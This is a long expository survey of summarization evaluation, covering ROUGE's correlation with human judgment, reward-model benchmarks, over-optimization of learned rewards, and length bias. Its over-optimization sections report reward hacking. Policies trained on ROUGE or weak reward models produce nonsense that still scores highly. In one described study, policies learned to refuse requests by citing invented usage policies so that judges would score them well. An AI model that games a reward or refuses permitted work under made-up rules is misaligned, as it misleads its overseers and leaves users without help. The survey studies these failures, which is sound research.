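SummEval used people who judged summaries against the article. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts rate the summaries of 16 systems from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and compared the results with automatic scores computed from 11 references per article. "Consistency" again means faithfulness, and "relevance" means content selection. These are the system-level taus:

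| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

ROUGE-1 therefore put about 70 per cent of pairs of systems in the right order for relevance, the quality it comes closest to measuring. Its higher figure for consistency is surprising, because ROUGE is calculated without the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the figure is higher because most of the systems copied heavily from the article. A metric can thus agree with ratings of a quality it doesn't measure if something it does measure accompanies that quality in the systems tested. The agreement may disappear with a different set of systems.

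All these figures are also imprecise, because a system-level correlation has only one data point per system. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2 on SummEval, a range that runs from no agreement to very strong agreement.

Computing each system's automatic score on all 11,490 test articles, instead of only the 100 that people had judged, made the intervals 51 per cent narrower on average for SummEval and 16 per cent narrower for REALSumm. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the human judgments, which are too expensive to collect for every article.

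Deutsch and colleagues then restricted the test to the comparisons researchers make in practice. In the recent papers they surveyed, a new system typically beat earlier ones on CNN/Daily Mail by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, so they included only pairs of systems within that margin.

| Kendall's tau for ROUGE-1 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of systems | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within 0.5 points | 0.08 | 0.00 |

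Their best estimate is that ROUGE does little or no better than a coin toss on close pairs. The problem was less severe for BERTScore, whose tau on SummEval was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

The estimates for close pairs are very rough because only about a fifth of the pairs in SummEval, or about 24, fall within 0.5 points. The human ranking is uncertain too. In simulations, two rankings from different samples of 100 articles had a tau of at most about 0.85. If people can't reliably say which of two systems is better, even an excellent metric will appear to match their judgments poorly. Deutsch and colleagues add that a long series of small ROUGE gains probably does reflect real progress, even though many of the individual gains do not.

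### Why agreement is weakest among the best outputs

A correlation can fall even if the metric hasn't become any less accurate. Suppose a metric's score equals true quality plus an unrelated error. If σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e that of the error, then

correlation of score with quality = σ_q ÷ √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

For a varied group of systems with σ_q = 10 and σ_e = 5, the correlation is 0.89. If we keep only the best systems, which are more alike, σ_q might fall to 2. The errors are as large as before, but the correlation drops to 0.37 because the systems differ less in quality. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

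Peyrard considered and rejected this explanation. The high-scoring summaries covered 38 per cent of the full range of scores and the summaries that people had judged covered 35 per cent, yet the metrics disagreed only about the high-scoring ones.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, tested the explanation by dividing TAC summaries into thirds according to their average score across metrics. If good summaries were a special case, metrics should disagree mainly in the top third. The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.69 over the full range, but 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.32 in the middle and 0.49 at the top. Agreement was poor within every third and, for this pair of metrics, best in the top third.

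The same team also found a flaw in another of Peyrard's tests. Peyrard took summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric and calculated what share beat it on all of them. The share fell as the given summary got better, which seemed to show growing disagreement among the metrics. But when Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metric scores with random numbers, the share fell in the same way.

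Peyrard's selection rule may explain the negative correlations, which a narrow range of quality alone would not produce. A summary with a low ROUGE-L score could enter the high-scoring group only by scoring well on another metric, so the rule favoured summaries on which the metrics disagreed. Grouping summaries by average score has a similar effect, because if two summaries have the same average and one scores higher on one metric, it must score lower on another. Neither experiment used human ratings, so they show when metrics disagree but cannot show when they are wrong.

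Restriction of range is probably only part of the explanation. A metric that counts shared words can easily detect a summary of the wrong event, or one that repeats a sentence three times. Summaries that all report the main facts differ more often in accuracy or coherence, which ROUGE measures poorly. Among these summaries, the differences it can detect are therefore smaller, but its errors are still large.

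*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of this pattern in other kinds of text generation, where metrics were better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium from good ones. It also reports that LLM judges, large language models prompted to score texts, agree with people better than older metrics do, but that their correlations with human judgments remain low to moderate and vary widely.

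For a reward, the problem grows during training, because the policy's summaries become more alike in quality as it improves. The reward then has to distinguish between summaries that are all fairly good.

### Could ROUGE pick out good summaries?

Testing ROUGE as a reward requires examining individual summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did this with 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had five summaries, the reference and one from each of four systems, and five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1.

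ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation of only 0.29 with these ratings. The researchers also measured how well it identified the best summaries, because those are the ones a policy should learn from. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of the summaries selected by the metric that were good, and recall is the share of good summaries that it selected.

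| Score | Spearman correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference (BERT) | 0.31 | 44% | 48% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

More than half of the summaries that ROUGE selected as good were not. Random selection would have had a precision of at most 40 per cent, ignoring ties, because only two summaries out of five could qualify. Its precision was probably lower, because a good summary also had to meet a minimum rating, so ROUGE may have done better than chance, but not by much.

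The learned reward used the language model BERT to represent the article and the summary as numbers. A small neural network turned these numbers into a score without using the reference summary. Böhm and colleagues trained the reward on pairs of summaries with the same kind of loss that Stiennon and colleagues used a year later. Training it to predict the ratings directly gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.49.

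The learned reward was clearly better than ROUGE, but 44 per cent of the summaries it picked as good were not good. The test was also favourable, because the summaries held back for it came from the same four systems and news sites as the training summaries. The result therefore does not show how the reward would score a different kind of summary.

They then trained summarizers with the learned reward. The cleaner of their two comparisons used ExtAbsRL, a system that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them. One version learned to select sentences using ROUGE as the reward, and the other using the learned reward.

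| Reward used in training | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1 to 3) | Articles on which it rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned reward | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The version trained on ROUGE had a higher ROUGE score but a lower human rating. Its summaries also contained redundant sentences in six cases, compared with two for the other version. Three people rated summaries of only 20 articles, but the difference was statistically significant.

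The second comparison used purely extractive systems, and human raters again reversed the order given by ROUGE. A system trained with the learned reward had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the three but the highest average human rating, 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. But the systems differed in design as well as in reward, and the researchers had given theirs a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences. Choosing those sentences is already a strong strategy for news articles, so the higher rating can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

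Böhm and colleagues distinguish a good reward from a good evaluation metric. A metric should rank summaries of every quality across different kinds of systems and genres, whereas a reward can be specific to one task and mainly needs to separate the best summaries from mediocre and bad ones. A metric can therefore correlate very well with human judgment at the system level and still make a poor reward, if the correlation comes from identifying bad systems.

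### What a benchmark says about a reward model

Developers now test reward models on benchmarks before using them. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scores the better answer above the worse ones. The answers in each case respond to the same prompt, so accuracy measures agreement within a source, which is what training requires. The remaining question is whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

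Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this for their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts on six topics, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

In the first test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question in a separate test set. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, a procedure known as best-of-N, and the researchers measured the quality of the selected answers. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected was 0.87.

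The second test used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests of ability. The benchmark roughly identified the reward models that were too weak to be useful. Above that level, a higher benchmark score made little difference. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, about as good as a model trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3 on the nine tests.

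Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. This happened when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The difference in lineage could be small, since the policy and some of the unsuccessful reward models descended from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but had received different further training. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than use the finished reward model.

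One reason for the contrast is that best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, while PPO changes it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy is always measured on a particular set of answers. During training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, which may differ greatly from the answers in a benchmark.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Two reward models that both rank every pair of summaries correctly have the same accuracy and lead to the same best-of-N choices, even if the typical gap between scores is 2 points for one and 0.02 for the other. But in the earlier example of the KL penalty, making a summary ten times as probable adds a penalty of about 0.23 points. A gap of 2 points easily exceeds that penalty and a gap of 0.02 does not, so the second model would barely change the policy.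 According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training, in addition to its accuracy.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well the policies did, while their accuracy on the study's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60 per cent.

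*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of policies trained with these models. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also checks whether the reasoning is sound. This suggests that some models chose the right answer for the wrong reasons, and that training then rewarded those reasons.

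Restriction of range also affects these results. The reward models in *R-Align* all had accuracies between about 73 and 76 per cent, so accuracy could hardly have separated the good ones from the bad. The 113 models in the best-of-N test had a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A developer choosing among the leading reward models is closer to the first case. Similarly, ROUGE's correlation with human judgment across all the systems in TAC is little help to a researcher comparing two recent summarizers.

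The more favourable figures also come mainly from the people who built the benchmark or score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, likewise reports that it predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks. These claims may all be correct for the policies and tasks the researchers tried. But MoverScore and JS-2 were the best metrics on TAC data and not on newer systems, so the benchmarks need testing on policies their developers did not choose.

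Each PPO result in RewardBench 2 is from the best checkpoint found across several training settings. This is a reasonable way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it doesn't show what happens to the policy if training continues past that checkpoint.

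## What happens to a score when a system is trained on it

When a score serves as a reward, it determines which summaries the policy writes, so the policy can get a higher reward by exploiting any mistake in the score. Best-of-N has a milder version of this effect because it returns the summaries that the score ranks highest, including those it ranks too high. By contrast, when a researcher uses ROUGE to compare two finished summarizers, the score has no effect on what the summaries say.

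This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects into four types, two of which matter most here.

### Selecting on noise and leaving the valid range

Regressional Goodhart means selecting on noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus an unrelated error, the summaries with the highest scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have errors in their favour. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, then on average

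gain in quality = gain in score × σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

With the values used earlier for a varied group of systems, σ_q = 10 and σ_e = 5, 80 per cent of a gain in score reflects better quality. If all the summaries are fairly good and σ_q falls to 2, only 14 per cent does. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy was valid. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Quality can then fall while the score rises. If human ratings rise more slowly than the score, simple noise may be the whole explanation, but it can't explain ratings that fall as the score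 rises.

### ROUGE as a reward

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail with ROUGE-L as the reward, starting from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. For each article, the model wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable next word and another by choosing each word at random according to its probability. Training made the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower.

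A third version combined the two kinds of training:

loss = γ × (loss from the ROUGE-L reward) + (1 − γ) × (loss from imitation)

They set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also makes up for the different sizes of the two losses, this value doesn't mean that imitation hardly counted. Five crowd workers then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
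|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-L score and the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. The words "race", "in" and "and" all occur in the reference, so they count as matches. The summary also reports that Jenson Button, who never started the race, had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg. The article says Lewis Hamilton finished ahead of Rosberg, but most of the words match.

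The faults in the summaries depended on which scoring formula served as the reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

Raters scored the combined version slightly higher than imitation alone on both questions, so ROUGE-L was a useful reward as long as something else kept the summaries close to normal English. The KL term that Stiennon and colleagues added to their reward three years later has a similar effect.

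Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) looked for a better reward in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Their program takes a sentence from the article, removes a name, and has a question-answering system find the missing name using only the summary. A summary gets a high answer score if the system finds the right name, and a high confidence score if the system gives that name a high probability. On the summaries that people had rated for Paulus and colleagues, the confidence score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

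They combined these two scores with ROUGE-L, using equal weights in one version and weights fitted to the human ratings in another. Three people rated summaries of 50 new articles.

| Reward added to imitation | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
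| Three scores, fitted weights | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone did even more damage here than in 2017. The summaries often started sensibly and then turned into nonsense. ROUGE-L rose, but ROUGE-2 fell. Checking a second metric can therefore reveal a problem with little effort, but it isn't reliable, because ROUGE-2 rose slightly in the 2017 experiment while readability collapsed.

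The combined rewards raised relevance, and the fitted weights did so with almost no loss of readability. The reward may not explain all of this, because Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for these versions, which gave imitation much more weight than Paulus and colleagues had. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, since both used the same γ. With equal weights, ROUGE-L made up a third of the total weight instead of less than a quarter, and readability was one point lower.

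### A reward learned from preferences

Böhm and colleagues had shown that people could prefer summaries from a system trained on a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale and took great care over the labels. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. In one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

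Labelers usually preferred the resulting policies' summaries to the reference summaries, which people had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. For a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65 per cent even after a correction for length.

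The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, to see how far they could optimize the reward. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

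The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the imitation model, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies behind the main results. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's ex follow nearly the same pattern, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

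Another of their tests suggests where the plea may have come from. They took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a closing question usually belongs in the summary, and the smaller model seems to have learned to reward it everywhere. The link to the strange summaries is only plausible, because an earlier reward model produced them.

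The researchers also compared ROUGE with three reward models by using each to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries of each post, a method called best-of-N. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

They also measured how often each score agreed with a labeler about two summaries from the same policy, where guessing would be right half the time:

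| | Summaries from the imitation-trained model | Summaries from the policy trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |

On the better policy's summaries, ROUGE was no better than chance at predicting which summary labelers would prefer. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by about as many percentage points as ROUGE's, but it had started higher and still agreed with them 62 per cent of the time. Labelers also agreed less with one another on these summaries, so the larger reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did.

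### Formulas for over-optimization

Measuring such curves with people is expensive because every point needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model and treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

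Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 64, for instance, KL is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17, and d is 1.78. The divergence grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score, measured from the starting policy, follows these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

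reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. These curves summarize the data well but are not derived from theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

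"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the part of the shortfall reflected in α mainly to noise, and the part reflected in β mainly to text outside the range the proxy had learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined later and more gradually. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL as those of smaller policies.

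Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

However, optimizing an imperfect proxy need not produce a rise and then a fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-N can't make the answers worse. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimization selects.

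### Measurements with current reward models and judges

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, not on its average accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores 95 per cent of summaries correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 5 per cent, which are bad. If the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is chosen, there is a 56 per cent chance that it is a bad one, and with 64 candidates the chance is 96 per cent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates this kind of fault by reversing a reward model's ranking of summaries of a Reddit post only among its top scores, and identifies best-of-N as particularly vulnerable.

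Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict from a set of human ratings how much a given proxy will help. For gentle optimization, they derive

gain in human rating ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a KL of 0.1, the first term is about 0.22 standard deviations. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, which the correlation doesn't measure. If B is negative, the gain starts to level off.

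They estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest. On the SummEval summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, predictions using both terms had smaller errors than predictions using A alone. This supports the case against relying on correlations, but only for very light optimization, because the largest KL they tested was 0.10 and even choosing the better of two summaries has a KL of 0.19. When they trained a real policy, it gained about half of what the idealized calculation gives for the same KL.

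Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, runs from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score under best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. The peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M itself fitted badly (0.571).

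More labels therefore help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The pattern also held with enough added noise to change a third of the labels.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After training, the gap between the two kinds in agreement with the gold judge was much smaller than before.

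Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern, in which scores from the training judge rose while scores from the gold judge fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold judge as well, but the researchers read the answers and found that these scores were misleading. A typical answer refused the request as a violation of the usage policy, quoted a policy invented to fit the request, and ended with a favorable assessment of the refusal.

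The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark scored by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter policy using it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

### Limits on KL and fresh labels

The most common protection is to limit how far the policy may move. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It made the policy stop sooner, but the gold score at a given distance was the same whatever the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty and left it out by default.

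If the penalty mainly determines when training stops, someone has to know how far training should go. Aouad and colleagues argue that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A tighter limit leaves information in the labels unused, and a looser one allows changes that the labels can't guide. This rule shows how to adjust the limit as the amount of data changes, but it doesn't give a number that is safe for every task.

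A small KL is no guarantee in any case. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained to answer legal questions and checks it on 84 held-out examples early in training:

| Training step | KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by a third while the KL stayed below 0.01. The model may have changed more than that suggests, since training software often records KL per token. At 0.0073 per token, a 300-token answer would have a KL of about 2. Even so, the result fits a warning by Gao and colleagues that small, well-targeted changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL limit. KL also can't be compared across methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-N for the same gain in reward.

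The other main protection is to collect new labels as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of text the policy now produces. Stiennon and colleagues did this over several rounds. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons, all involving reference summaries or an early imitation model. The data for the last one also included thousands of comparisons between summaries from policies trained on earlier rewards.

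Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. A single round peaks at a score of β × d, so covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the score to about 2.4 times that peak. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. New labels also would not reduce the losses from noise, because they help only with text that the old reward model had not learned to score.

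In practice, repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but each round seems to add less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle with a gold reward model in place of people. Penalties on single features, such as length, are a more targeted remedy, which a later section covers.

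### Whether a learned reward only postpones the failure

A sceptic could argue that learned rewards still fail under optimization, as ROUGE did. Training on ROUGE produced broken sentences, and training on the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues produced "pls halp" once they optimized against it far enough. Gao and colleagues found that better reward models had a smaller β, but never zero, and with any positive β the formula predicts that enough optimization will destroy the whole gain.

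That last step is too strong, because the formula describes a limited range of experiments and some imperfect proxies never cause a decline. But the sceptic's case doesn't depend on it, because no test on a fixed set of summaries can rule out serious errors in text the policy has not yet written.

Developers don't have to optimize a reward without limit. Stiennon and colleagues stopped at a KL divergence of 14 to 18, and people preferred their policies' summaries to the references. By that standard even ROUGE was useful, since Paulus and colleagues got better summaries by combining it with imitation. A learned reward lets quality rise higher and allows more optimization before quality declines, which is all a developer needs from it.

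I find no experiment here that refutes this reply, but it depends on being able to tell when quality has peaked.

The reward can't show this because it keeps rising. Someone has to measure quality separately during training, using a measure that doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the gold judge was supposed to provide that check, but its scores gave no reason to stop. People discovered the invented usage policies only when they read the model's output.

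## How length inflates measured quality

A score has length bias if it rises with length by more than the added content is worth. Suppose a summary reports that a storm closed an airport for six hours and stranded 400 passengers. Adding that the airport has reopened would improve the summary, but adding that it was a difficult day for travellers would only make it longer.

Longer summaries have room for more facts, and a measure of content should give credit for them, so a score can rise with length without being biased. Most experiments show only that scores and length rise together, which would happen whether or not the score was biased. To distinguish the two cases, summarization researchers either compared summaries of the same length or measured how much a score rises when text chosen without skill is added.

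### From fixed lengths to F1

DUC dealt with length by setting it in advance. In 2001 and 2002, NIST asked for summaries of several lengths, from 10 to 400 words, and compared each with references of the same length. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018) recounts that writing so many references was expensive, and later evaluations used one length per text. NIST had also noticed that systems tended to rank similarly at different lengths.

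Shapira and colleagues found only limited similarity between system rankings at different summary lengths. In the 2001 data, the human rankings of systems at 50 words and at 400 words had a Spearman correlation of 0.61, and the best system at 50 words ranked sixth at both 200 and 400. Fixing the length makes a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that length.

They also suggested measuring the marginal value of a longer summary, which is the ROUGE score it gains per additional word. When they scored summaries of every length against the same 50-word references, one system's 400-word summaries scored lower than other systems' 200-word summaries. A developer using that system might reasonably stop at 200 words.

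The fixed length limits disappeared as neural networks took over summarization from about 2015. Nallapati and colleagues then replaced recall with F1 because F1 "can penalize longer summaries", and most later papers did the same without further discussion.

Extra words do lower precision unless enough of them match. But whether they lower F1 depends on how many match. If a candidate of c words and a reference of r words share m words, the formula for ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to

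F1 = 2m ÷ (c + r)

Adding words to a summary raises its F1 whenever the share that matches the reference is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, just over one in five of the new words need to match. Words like "the" and "of" help reach that level as long as the reference still contains unmatched copies of them, so F1 can keep rising with length until new matches become scarce.

In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) varied the length of CNN/Daily Mail summaries from four systems, one of which picked whole sentences from the article at random. For all four, F1 climbed steeply at first, stopped improving by about 100 words and then declined slowly. Most neural summarizers write fewer than 100 words, a range in which even random sentences score higher if there are more of them. Changing the metric to similarity in meaning did not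 solve the problem. Measured with five numerical representations of text, the similarity between the article's opening and the reference also rose with the opening's length, up to about 100 words.

Headlines show a similar effect. In *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020) studied a dataset for shortening a news article's first sentence into a headline. The reference headlines average 8 words, so the usual baseline copies the sentence's first 8 words. Copying about 18 words instead raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points. The outputs of systems in earlier papers averaged between 9 and 15 words, so some of the apparent progress may have come from length. Schumann and colleagues recommend comparing systems only within the same length bracket, which revives a loose form of DUC's limit.

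### Dividing by a random system's score

Sun and colleagues wanted to compare systems that write at different lengths. Dividing F1 by the number of words would not work because F1 doesn't rise in a straight line. They also rejected a penalty for being longer or shorter than the reference, since this would assume that the reference has the ideal length. Instead they calculated

normalized score = system's F1 ÷ F1 of random sentences with the same average length

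A score of 1.40 means that the system does 40 per cent better than random selection. They applied this to 16 systems, whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. These are some of the results:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 at that length | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences, then compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
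| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Extracted sentences, not compressed | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

The random scores rise by five points from the shortest summaries to the longest. Papers often reported smaller gains than that as progress.

Correcting for length reverses a well-known result. In 2017, the best model from See and colleagues, the pointer-generator with coverage, scored below lead-3, the baseline that uses the article's first three sentences as the summary. The model's summaries are 23 words shorter than lead-3's, and after the correction it scores higher, 1.403 to 1.351. The correction doesn't always favour the shorter system. The uncompressed extractive system produces summaries almost as long as lead-3's and beats it with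 and without the correction, so its higher F1 was not due to length.

The normalized score has its own bias, toward short summaries. Sun and colleagues point out that it is easier to beat a random system by a wide margin when summaries are short. TextRank is the same method at both limits in the table, yet its normalized score is higher at 50 words than at 70. This means that it chose its first 50 words better than the next 20, though those 20 may still be useful to a reader. Because the normalized score measures how efficiently a system uses its space, a developer who optimized it could end up with summaries that are too short.

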